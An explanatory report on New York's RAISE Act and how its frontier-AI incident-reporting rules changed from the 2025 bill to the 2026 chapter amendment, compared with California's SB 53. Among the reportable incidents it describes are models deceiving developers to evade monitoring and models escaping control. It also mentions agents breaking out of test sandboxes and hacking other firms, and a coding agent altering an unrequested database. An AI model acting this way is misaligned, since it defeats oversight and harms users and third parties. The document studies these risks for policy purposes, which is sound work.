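# New York's RAISE Act: how its AI incident reporting rules changed from the 2025 bill to the 2026 amendment

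## What the RAISE Act regulates, and how New York rewrites a law after signing it

New York State's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, requires the companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence models to publish information about their safety practices and to report serious safety incidents to a state office within 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. California has had a similar law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, and Illinois has also enacted one, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank.

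Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, but companies will have to obey a different version of it from January 2027. The sponsors' statement that day, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), described a law with a new oversight office inside the state's financial regulator and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill she signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), created no such office and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The sponsors were describing a second bill, not yet introduced, that Hochul and the Legislature had agreed would replace the first.

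This second kind of bill is called a chapter amendment. Both houses passed the June 2025 bill, and Hochul signed it in December. The RAISE Act's chapter amendment then repealed that entire text and replaced it with a new article, which is the final law.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn and Assemblymember Alex Bores of Manhattan, both Democrats, sponsored the act. Hochul, also a Democrat, negotiated the changes with Bores and the legislative leaders. Attorney General Letitia James, the state's chief legal officer, can sue large companies that break the law. In November she announced a team for that work, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The incident reports will go to the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT), which is part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the regulator of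 banks and insurers. DIGIT gained its first full-time employee only in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

### Frontier models and the computing threshold

A frontier model ordinarily means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind the leading chatbots and software agents. The final law, in the text from the New York State Senate, defines it as a "foundation model" trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer.

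The threshold is 10^26 operations, or a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip performing a quadrillion operations per second would take more than 3,000 years to reach it, and ten thousand such chips running nonstop would take just under four months.

There are practical reasons to count computation rather than measure danger, which has no agreed unit. Nobody can test a finished model's abilities before it exists, but a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take, because it must secure the chips and money in advance. The final law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and it counts the computing power the developer intends to use as well as the power already used. A company can therefore come under the law before its model is finished. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models, and runs of this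 size are expensive enough to leave most AI companies outside the law.

The measure is still crude because it tracks the resources that went into a model, not what the model can do. A developer with a more efficient method, such as distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), may build an equally capable model below the threshold. The June 2025 bill expressly covered some distilled models, but the final law dropped that provision, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), an analysis by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation. The threshold is also fixed in the statute, so changing it will take another act of the Legislature.

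Many of the heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The June 2025 bill instead defined a "large developer" as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. Both versions cover only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

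### What incident reports are for

The event that a developer must report under the final law is a "critical safety incident". The definition has four branches:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury (the weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs);
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
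- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The RAISE Act defines "catastrophic risk", in outline, as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The June 2025 bill used a broader term, "safety incident", for the events it made reportable.

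Developers are usually the first to learn of such events and may be the only ones, since nobody outside the company can notice if a model evades its monitors during internal use. The Legislature gave early warning as its main reason for the reporting duty. In the findings that precede the final law, it called timely reporting essential if authorities are to hear promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and it wanted the government to be able to notice when models acquire threatening capabilities. Spangler mentions several cases from 2026 in which developers' AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Not all such cases would meet the final law's definition, but a regulator would want to hear about them from the developer within days.

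Reports can also help one company learn from another's accident, though the final law provides for this only indirectly. Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, so a competitor cannot request them. Beginning in January 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It may also pass individual reports to other government bodies. A year is a long time to wait for this information in the AI industry. Because few companies are above the threshold, a summary that conceals their identities may also have to leave out much of the useful detail.

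The third purpose is enforcement. The Attorney General can seek a fine from a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident, and DIGIT must consider forwarding the reports it receives to her. Having an incident is not in itself a violation. If a company expected a fine for every incident, it would have a strong reason to conclude that none had occurred. Large companies still have some of that incentive, because a report may reveal that a company failed to follow its own published safety framework, which is a violation.

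AEI argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start regulating a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The Legislature made a narrower observation in its findings, that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information.

### How a chapter amendment works

Under the section of the state constitution reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto*, a governor may sign a bill or return it with her objections. If she returns it, two-thirds of the members elected to each house can pass it over her veto. While the Legislature is in session, a bill she neither signs nor returns within ten days, not counting Sundays, becomes law without her signature. After the final adjournment she has thirty days, and a bill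 she has not approved by then does not become law. The section has no provision for approving only part of a bill, except for individual items of spending, or for approving a bill on condition that it changes. Chapter amendments let governors do something close to conditional approval.

The Senate passed the June 2025 bill on June 12 by 58 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed it the same day, according to the legislative log copied in PRIA's bill tracker entry, *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*.

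The bill must then go to the governor, and the constitutional time limit for acting on it starts at delivery, which can come months after passage. The RAISE Act reached Hochul on December 9, almost half a year after the votes, and she signed it on December 19. If the ten-day limit applied, it would have run out on December 20.

Negotiations take place in this interval and may continue up to the deadline. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by an open-government advocacy group, lists the usual participants: the governor, the Assembly speaker, the Senate majority leader, the bill's sponsors and their staffs. The talks are closed to the public, but lobbyists, advocates and state agencies try to influence them from outside.

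The governor's leverage is the veto, which she does not always have to threaten openly. "Sometimes you got to swallow it," State Senator Diane Savino said in City & State New York's *How chapter amendments are helping Gov. Kathy Hochul keep legislators happy* (2021), recalling a deal that exempted New York City's public housing authority from a bill on mold. Legislators also have some leverage, because vetoing a popular bill looks bad, and they sometimes hold out if they suspect a bluff. MultiState reports that the veto threat was explicit for the RAISE Act. The Senate passed the bill in June with far more than the 42 of 63 votes needed there to override a veto, but senators who supported the bill would not necessarily have voted to override the governor six months later.

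Once the two sides agree, the governor signs the original bill and usually issues an approval memorandum. The memorandum is optional, according to the glossary in the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process*, but becomes part of the bill's legislative history if the governor writes one. In her memorandum on the RAISE Act, Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement on "certain clarifications" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*), but the agreement ended in the repeal of the entire article. The public cannot read the text of the agreed changes until the second bill appears, and Reinvent Albany cautions that approval memoranda usually describe the changes only in general terms and sometimes omit specifics.

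The second bill comes in the next session, under its own number and typically with the original sponsors. Both houses must pass it and the governor must sign it, most often between January and March. Its changes can be trivial or sweeping. In 2022 Hochul agreed to restore the state comptroller's power to review certain contracts in advance if the threshold for review rose from $85,000 to $125,000, which observers considered a fairly small change. But a chapter amendment can also undo what the Legislature meant to do, according to Reinvent Albany. Chapter amendments are common. City & State New York counted 33 approval messages among nearly 600 bills signed by early November 2021, before the busiest weeks of the year.

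### What holds the bargain together

No law requires the Legislature to pass the second bill. The law firm Davis Polk describes passage of the amendments as a condition of Hochul's approval, which is accurate politically. Legally, her approval was complete on December 19, when the June 2025 bill became Chapter 699 of the laws of 2025. If legislators had then done nothing, the June bill would have remained law, with its higher fines.

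In practice the Legislature keeps its side of the deal. Reinvent Albany wrote in October 2023 that it knew of no chapter amendment that anyone had stopped or vetoed, even though the agreement is informal as far as it could tell. The agreement probably holds because both sides expect to bargain again. Hundreds of bills go to the governor every year, and a Legislature that took her signature and dropped the amendment would gain one statute but lose her trust on all the others. The leaders who make the promise also control which bills come to a vote, which makes it easier to keep. The arrangement can also survive a change of party control. In 2019 a new Democratic majority in the Senate passed six chapter amendments to bills from the previous year, though this was a mild test because the original bills had passed with almost no opposition.

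Timing is a weaker point, because the signed text is law until the amendment replaces it. The June 2025 bill was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, March 19, 2026, but the amendment was not ready by then. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), another copy of the legislative log, lists the amendment as passing the Assembly on March 11, reaching Hochul on March 20 and being signed on March 27. On a plain reading, the old text was in force for eight days. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives March 19 as the date of entry into force, but the duties it lists come from the final law, which Hochul had not yet signed on that date. The amendment immediately moved the effective date to January 1, 2027, when the old article is repealed and the new one takes effect.

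Meanwhile, lawyers advising AI companies had to decide which version to explain. On December 23, Berman and Oberfield told their readers to expect enforcement in the spring, as the signed bill provided. Ten days later, Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, analyzed the agreed version with its 2027 date and noted that the statute "as literally enacted" differed.

### Timeline

The legislative dates from June 2025 onward come from the logs copied by PRIA and BillSponsor. The one exception is the introduction of the Assembly's amendment bill, which MultiState dates to the day before the 2026 session began. The date of the first Assembly bill comes from the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025).

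| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 5, 2025 | Bores introduces the bill in the Assembly as A6453 |
| March 27, 2025 | Gounardes introduces it in the Senate as S6953 |
| June 12, 2025 | Both houses pass the amended version, S6953-B/A6453-B; the Senate vote is 58 to 1 |
| December 9, 2025 | The bill goes to the governor |
| December 19, 2025 | Hochul signs it as Chapter 699, with Approval Memorandum 76 |
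| January 6, 2026 | Legislators introduce the chapter amendment in the Assembly as A9449; the Senate version, S8828, goes to committee two days later |
| January 28, 2026 | The Senate passes S8828 |
| March 11, 2026 | The Assembly passes S8828 |
| March 19, 2026 | Ninetieth day after the first signing, when the June 2025 bill was due to take effect |
| March 27, 2026 | Hochul signs the chapter amendment as Chapter 96 |
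| January 1, 2027 | The final law takes effect |

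## The bill the Legislature passed in June 2025

According to the New York State Senate's official print, the bill that Gounardes introduced in March 2025 already required a large developer to disclose each safety incident within 72 hours, but only to the Attorney General. The bill also required annual independent audits and protected employees who warned of catastrophic risks. The sponsors amended it twice before both houses voted on June 12. They dropped the audits and the employee protections and added a second recipient for the reports, but did not change the deadline or the required contents of a report.

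### How the text changed between March and June

New York reprints a bill whenever its sponsors amend it and adds a letter to the bill number. The Senate printed S6953-A on June 3 and S6953-B on June 9, according to Open States (2025), a public database of state legislation. The Assembly first reprinted its companion bill on May 16 and did so again on June 9, according to Open States' *A 6453* (2025).

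The New York State Senate's June 3 reprint removed the Attorney General as a recipient. Reports would go only to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, the state agency that prepares for terrorism and disasters, which would have to share them with the Attorney General if she asked. This was awkward because she was the only official who could sue under the bill, and she might not have known there was a report to ask for. The June 9 reprint restored her as a recipient alongside the Division.

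| | March 27 (S6953) | June 3 (S6953-A) | June 9 (S6953-B), the passed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services; Attorney General on request | Both |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee protections | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety protocol before a newcomer's first qualifying training run | Yes | Yes | No |
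| Basis of the maximum fine | Share of computing costs | Fixed sum | Fixed sum |

The audits and employee protections thus stayed in the bill until three days before the vote. Both were relevant to incident reporting. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and been required to list any noncompliance with the section that contained the reporting duty, so an audit might have revealed an incident that the company had not reported. Employees could have gone to the Attorney General if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed an unreasonable or substantial risk of catastrophe, even if the company was obeying the law. The protection would also have covered corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. Without these provisions, the state would have depended much more on what developers chose to tell it.

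Bores had defended both provisions while they were still in the bill, in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *The RAISE Act*. He called third-party audits "really core to the bill" and said whistleblower protections were the one part that everyone agreed on. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that the audit requirement had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. Days after the vote, a California working group on frontier AI recommended third-party audits in its final report. Bores told MultiState that his office believed New York's Labor Law already covered most or all of the conduct that the whistleblower protections addressed. In the podcast, he had described those protections as a small addition to existing whistleblower law, for catastrophic risks that might not involve anything illegal.

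### Who had to report, when and what

Under the passed bill, in the official print from the New York State Senate, only a "large developer" had to report incidents. To qualify, a company had to have already trained at least one frontier model, so a company still training its first would not have had to report the theft of its partly trained weights. Universities were exempt when doing academic research. A company that bought all the rights to a model took over the seller's obligations.

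Few companies met the definition. Bores put the number in the single digits, or perhaps just above, and MultiState named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the likely candidates. *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause reading of the passed bill by the blogger thezvi, cited the research group Epoch AI in reporting that only one model, xAI's Grok 3, had probably passed 10^26 operations by June 2025. The duty might therefore have applied to a single company at first, and to others as they trained larger models.

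The 72-hour reporting period began when a developer learned of a safety incident or learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. The second trigger matters more in practice, because companies seldom learn of a security breach all at once. A developer that notices unexplained traffic leaving the servers where it keeps its model weights may need weeks to find out what happened. With only the first trigger, it could investigate for a month and then claim that it had learned of the theft on the last day. Under the second, the period starts once the developer has enough facts to support the belief, whether or not anyone there has drawn the conclusion.

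The deadline ran from discovery, so a company that found out about a year-old theft would still have had three days. The bill made no allowance for weekends. It also joined the two triggers with "or" without specifying that the earlier one governs, so a company's lawyers might have argued that it could choose the later one. But that reading would have let the company ignore the second trigger altogether, so a court would have had good reason to reject it.

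A report had to contain:

- the date of the safety incident;
- the reasons it qualified as a safety incident under the bill's definition;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it.

Thezvi, who strongly supported the bill, drafted a two-sentence sample to show how little a report might involve. In the first sentence, the company gave a date and reported that someone had gained unauthorized access to a frontier model. In the second, it said it was now more worried about future unauthorized access. The sample is probably a little too short, because the second required item called for a link between the access and a possible catastrophe, and worry about more break-ins does not supply one. A compliant report could still have fitted into a paragraph.

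The bill did not require the company to report the cause of the incident, describe the steps it had taken in response, or follow up once it knew more. It contained no rule on the confidentiality of incident reports and gave the Attorney General and the Division no instructions for handling them.

### Safety incidents and critical harm

The bill defined a safety incident as either a known case of "critical harm", its term for a catastrophe, or an event of one of four kinds that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The whole reporting duty therefore depended on the definition of critical harm.

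That definition required death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model also had to cause or materially enable the harm in one of two ways. The first was through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was through an AI model's conduct, with "no meaningful human intervention", that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, called this second route "automated crime", and Bores said he would use the phrase himself.

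The two routes left out many harms. For example, a criminal gang could have stolen $1 billion without causing critical harm as the bill defined it, if the gang used a model as a tool and directed it at each step.

The June 9 reprint had made the definition narrower. Earlier prints covered crimes that a model committed with "limited" human intervention, which would have taken in more cases of people and models acting together. The sponsors also changed the rule for harm that another person inflicts with a model's help. In March it was enough that the developer's activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. In the passed text those activities had to be a substantial factor, the other person's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable result, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. These changes also narrowed the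 reporting duty, although the sponsors did not touch the wording of the four kinds of event:

- a frontier model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested;
- theft, misuse, accidental release or escape of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- critical failure of technical or administrative controls, including those that limit changes to a model;
- unauthorized use of a frontier model.

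The June 9 reprint widened the reporting duty in one respect, by making known critical harm reportable in itself. Before that, critical harm was reportable only if it fit one of the four listed kinds of incident.

Without the condition about increased risk, the four kinds of incident would have covered much of an AI company's daily business. Software agents often do things that nobody asked for. Labenz told Bores about a friend whose coding agent hit an obstacle, tried another way and altered a database that the friend had not meant to change. Anyone who logs in with a colleague's password is using a model without authorization. Bores replied that such events might match one of the four descriptions, but companies would have to report them only if they raised the risk of critical harm. He said a company would have to report China stealing its code, but not a janitor seeing some code because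 an employee forgot to log out.

Under this condition, the event had to provide evidence that the company could demonstrate, so vague unease among the staff would not have been enough. The evidence also had to concern critical harm, so a flaw that made a model more useful to petty fraudsters would not have qualified, however many customers it affected. But nobody needed to have been hurt. The theft of the weights of a model that could help design a biological weapon would have been reportable at once, even if nobody had used them yet.

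The bill set no minimum for the increase in risk, however. If a filter meant to block questions about dangerous viruses failed for an hour, the risk of a catastrophe would be higher during that hour, if only slightly, and the failure might also suggest that the filter was unreliable in general. Labenz raised a similar case, in which a company releases a feature before completing its safety review. Bores thought that if the company had monitored the platform throughout and then turned the feature off, there was probably no real added risk. He added that his opinion was not binding and that he wanted to leave such judgments largely to the companies. The company would thus have decided first whether an incident was reportable, and with the audits gone, nobody outside it would have routinely checked that decision.

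### The ban on deployment

The reporting duty was in the same section as the bill's other rules for large developers. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to adopt a written safety and security protocol and publish it, with redactions where necessary. It also had to record its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and put in place appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The next subdivision prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical ...".

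Most of the RAISE Act fits MultiState's description of it as "primarily a transparency bill", but the ban limited what companies could do. The ban's text did not mention the developer's own conclusion about a model, so the Attorney General could have argued that a risk was unreasonable even if the company's tests had found nothing wrong. MultiState and Bores both described the ban more narrowly. MultiState said it applied to models that the developer itself determines would create an unreasonable risk, and Bores said a company should not release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous.

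The bill also defined "deploy" broadly. The definition included using a model, with exceptions only for training, evaluation and compliance with the law. Bores told Labenz that the bill would cover most internal deployments. The text supports that reading, under which a company that used an unreleased model for its everyday work was deploying it. Thezvi read the term more narrowly, as giving outsiders access to a model.

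The Attorney General would have received the incident reports and enforced the ban, so she could have used a report to help prove a breach. To explain why an event qualified, the company would usually have had to write that the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If the company then kept the model in use without fixing the problem, she would have had dated evidence that it knew of the danger. She could also have compared the report with the published protocol and argued that the safeguards had been inadequate from the start.

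A report alone would not have proved that a company had breached the ban. An increased risk is not necessarily unreasonable, since a very small risk can double and still be very small, and the company might have repaired the fault within hours. But the bill did not prevent the Attorney General from using a report against the company that filed it, which gave developers a reason to interpret "increased risk" narrowly or to write as little as possible. Two provisions discouraged this by making failure to report a violation, with the same maximum fine as a breach of the ban, and by prohibiting knowingly false or materially misleading statements and omissions in the required documents.

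### The case for the bill and the objections to it

The sponsors argued that the bill required little more of companies than they had already promised. Many large developers had voluntarily committed to write safety plans, but no law required them to follow through. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025), the senator compared the requirements to seatbelts and airbags and argued that no company should have an incentive to cut corners. Bores imagined a company that is two months behind its rivals and decides to skip a test. He also pointed to tobacco and oil companies that knew their products were harmful and publicly denied it. As evidence that the danger was close, Gounardes cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He said companies would have to disclose incidents such as the theft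 of a dangerous model or a model behaving dangerously.

After the bill passed, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticized the reporting duty in particular. He called the definition of a safety incident extremely broad and unclear, and the 72-hour deadline very short. He warned that companies would report too much and lose sight of the serious problems. Bores answered that financial firms already had the same deadline for reporting cyber incidents, and that the bill required only a short initial report. Thezvi likewise thought that writing a few sentences within three days could hardly interfere with an emergency response.

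These replies address the work of writing a report better than the difficulty of deciding whether one is required. The increased-risk condition excluded most trivial events but left borderline cases like the failed filter, which a company would have had three days to decide under threat of a fine. Clark's prediction of too many reports is therefore plausible, but it is not certain, because every unnecessary report would also have given the Attorney General possible evidence about the deployment ban.

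Labenz, who was sympathetic to the bill, pressed Bores on the meaning of "unreasonable risk". Developers cannot be sure that their tests reveal everything a model can do, and the bill did not specify how likely a catastrophe had to be. Labenz gave the example of a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic like COVID-19. If such a pandemic kills 10 million people, the model would cause 100 deaths on average, which is the bill's threshold for critical harm. Nobody can currently measure a model's risk that precisely. Bores's reply showed that the vagueness was deliberate. He said that the law often relies on what a reasonable person would do and that more exact rules would soon be out of date, though he acknowledged that this answer was unsatisfying. He added that he had received about as many requests for more detail as complaints about too much, and took this as a sign that the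 balance was about right.

A related objection concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download. Bores said the bill treated open and closed models alike. Labenz pointed out that equal treatment would still be harder on a company such as Meta, which cannot monitor a model after releasing its weights or stop users from removing its safety training. Bores agreed that some capabilities might be too dangerous to release openly. As far as he could tell, no existing product had reached that level, and he said the Legislature could change the law if the law began to shut down open development.

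The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, attacked the bill more broadly, calling it an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against it. Thezvi replied that none of those startups would have to do anything, because the bill applied only to large developers. The bill's text clearly supports him on this. Clark similarly argued that fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations could endanger smaller companies. Bores answered that courts generally keep maximum fines for severe violations, and the June 9 reprint did tie the amount to severity. Clark also objected that companies might get no chance to correct a deficient safety plan before enforcement began. Bores thought that a right to do so would make enforcement ineffective.

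Opponents also complained that the Legislature had rushed the bill, but Bores said he had sent drafts to five or six major AI developers, revised them and asked for comments again around December 2024, months before the bill's introduction. The final wording was three days old at the vote, though most of the last changes reduced what companies had to do. By thezvi's count, Assembly Democrats voted 95 to 0 for the bill, Assembly Republicans voted 24 to 22 for it, and the only Senate vote against it came from a Democrat.

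## California's SB 53 and the governor's proposal to copy it

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, while New York's bill was still waiting to go to Hochul. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. A California Legislature analysis described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor".

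In December, Hochul proposed replacing New York's entire bill with text from SB 53. The sponsors later won back the 72-hour deadline and some other provisions, but the final law still uses California's definition of a reportable incident.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds, three of which require that harm has already happened.

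| Kind of incident | Harm that must have occurred |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft | Death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

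Under SB 53, stolen weights or a loss of control must be reported if even one person is injured, however slightly, but other damage does not count, however large. If spies stole the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. Under the June 2025 bill, the same theft would have been reportable at once if it provided evidence of an increased risk of catastrophe. A model that escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of data would also fall outside SB 53, unless it had deceived the developer in the process. The statute does not define "loss of control".

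The casualty and damage figures in the table come from the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, including storing or using it, will materially contribute to harm on that scale, with lost property counted along with damaged property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

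- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not contribute materially.

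SB 53 sets its casualty threshold at more than 50, compared with at least 100 for "critical harm" in New York's June 2025 bill. It also covers a model's evasion of control even if the model commits no crime. But it names only four crimes besides cyberattacks, while New York's bill covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Because SB 53 requires the harm to come from a "single incident", a model that stole small sums from millions of people over a year might never reach the $1 billion threshold, depending on whether a court treated the thefts as one incident or many.

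Deception is reportable only if the model deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Lying to a customer does not count. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Companies routinely test whether their models will deceive them, and without this exception they would have to report deception they had deliberately elicited. Finally, the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk. The June 2025 bill had no such minimum, which is why a filter that failed for an hour was a hard case.

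The legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the definition undermines the purpose of reporting. Determining whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident shows increased risk, often requires the kind of information that a report is supposed to supply. And the government is unlikely to need a report to learn of an event that killed dozens of people. Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even without harm. The narrow definition does largely avoid the problem that Jack Clark of Anthropic had raised about New York's bill, that companies would overwhelm the state with trivial reports. But the reports that both states require are so short that a few unnecessary ones would be little burden.

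### Deadlines, recipients and internal use

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, but does not define the word. It also lacks the June 2025 bill's second trigger, which started the deadline once a company had facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. A company with strong suspicions could therefore argue that it had not yet discovered anything. If model weights are stolen, the 15 days cannot begin until someone is injured, because the theft is not a critical safety incident before then.

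If the developer finds that a critical safety incident puts anyone in immediate danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within a shorter deadline of 24 hours. This rule also applies only to critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover a stolen model that is about to cause its first death if no model has deceived its developer.

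The ordinary reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Every frontier developer must report, whatever its revenue. Members of the public may also report incidents through the same online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review the developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

A report contains the same three items as under New York's June bill, plus whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

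SB 53 also exempts incident reports from California's public records law, while New York's bill had left open whether its reports would be exempt. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may still send the reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

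Whether or not an incident has occurred, large frontier developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are also confidential. They matter because SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so a company can use a model internally for months before it must publish anything about it. But a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarize, and Arnold and Llerena warn that duties of this type give companies an incentive to assess less unless the law sets minimum requirements for the assessments. SB 53 sets few such requirements, and although large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess risks from internal use, they write it themselves.

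### Hochul's opening proposal

The governor's office sent its proposal to legislators on December 9, 2025, the same day the legislative log records the bill's delivery to her. The proposal's date is inferred from the account of David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, who wrote that the office issued it on a Tuesday, starting ten days of negotiation that ended on December 19. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), which drew on a copy of the draft, described a chapter amendment that crossed out the whole RAISE Act and substituted language "taken nearly verbatim" from SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), published on December 11 and based on people who had read the document, described it the same way, as did Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. The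 accounts by City & State, Dayen and Lapowsky are more detailed and agree on what would have changed.

| | June 2025 bill | Hochul's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, with an exception for imminent risk of death |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Deployment prohibited | No prohibition |
| Test for a large company | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
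| Models trained by distillation | Some covered | No provision |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million |
| Summaries of risk assessments | Not required | Every three months |

Dayen noted a subtler change as well. The June bill's safety "protocol" became a "framework" that describes a developer's general approach.

City & State and Lapowsky both wrote that the proposal would have required companies to report only after harm had occurred. If the draft kept SB 53's definition, this was true of three kinds of incident, but companies would also have had to report deception that caused no harm. Both also raised the concern that the revenue test would exempt well-funded companies with few sales. SB 53 does exempt such companies from the duties it reserves for large developers, such as publishing a safety framework, but it requires every frontier developer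 to report incidents, even one still training its first model. New York's June bill did not cover developers at that stage, so a faithful copy of SB 53 would have been broader on this point than the bill it replaced.

The sponsors regarded SB 53 as a floor and had wanted a stronger law from the start. Neither sponsor would discuss the governor's proposal on the record. People familiar with the talks told City & State that the legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy, that the governor's office had presented it as take-it-or-leave-it, and that a veto looked likely if this was her final offer. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it. The large developers already had to obey the same rules in California, so the main change would have been that New York's Attorney General could punish violations.

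### Lobbying over the two laws

The objection to copying SB 53 was partly about its history. City & State, Dayen and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* all report that its authors had weakened it under industry pressure, and Dayen names OpenAI among the companies that had a say. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the changes to lobbying. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The enacted law does not. Wiener told KQED in July 2026 that he still considered the law strong, and that he had worked with Newsom to produce a bill the governor would sign.

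Lapowsky cites earlier reporting that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 in New York in 2025 to oppose AI regulation. Dayen describes texts from the group urging New Yorkers to oppose the RAISE Act. He also reports that the industry association Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, had each recently held a fundraiser for Hochul.

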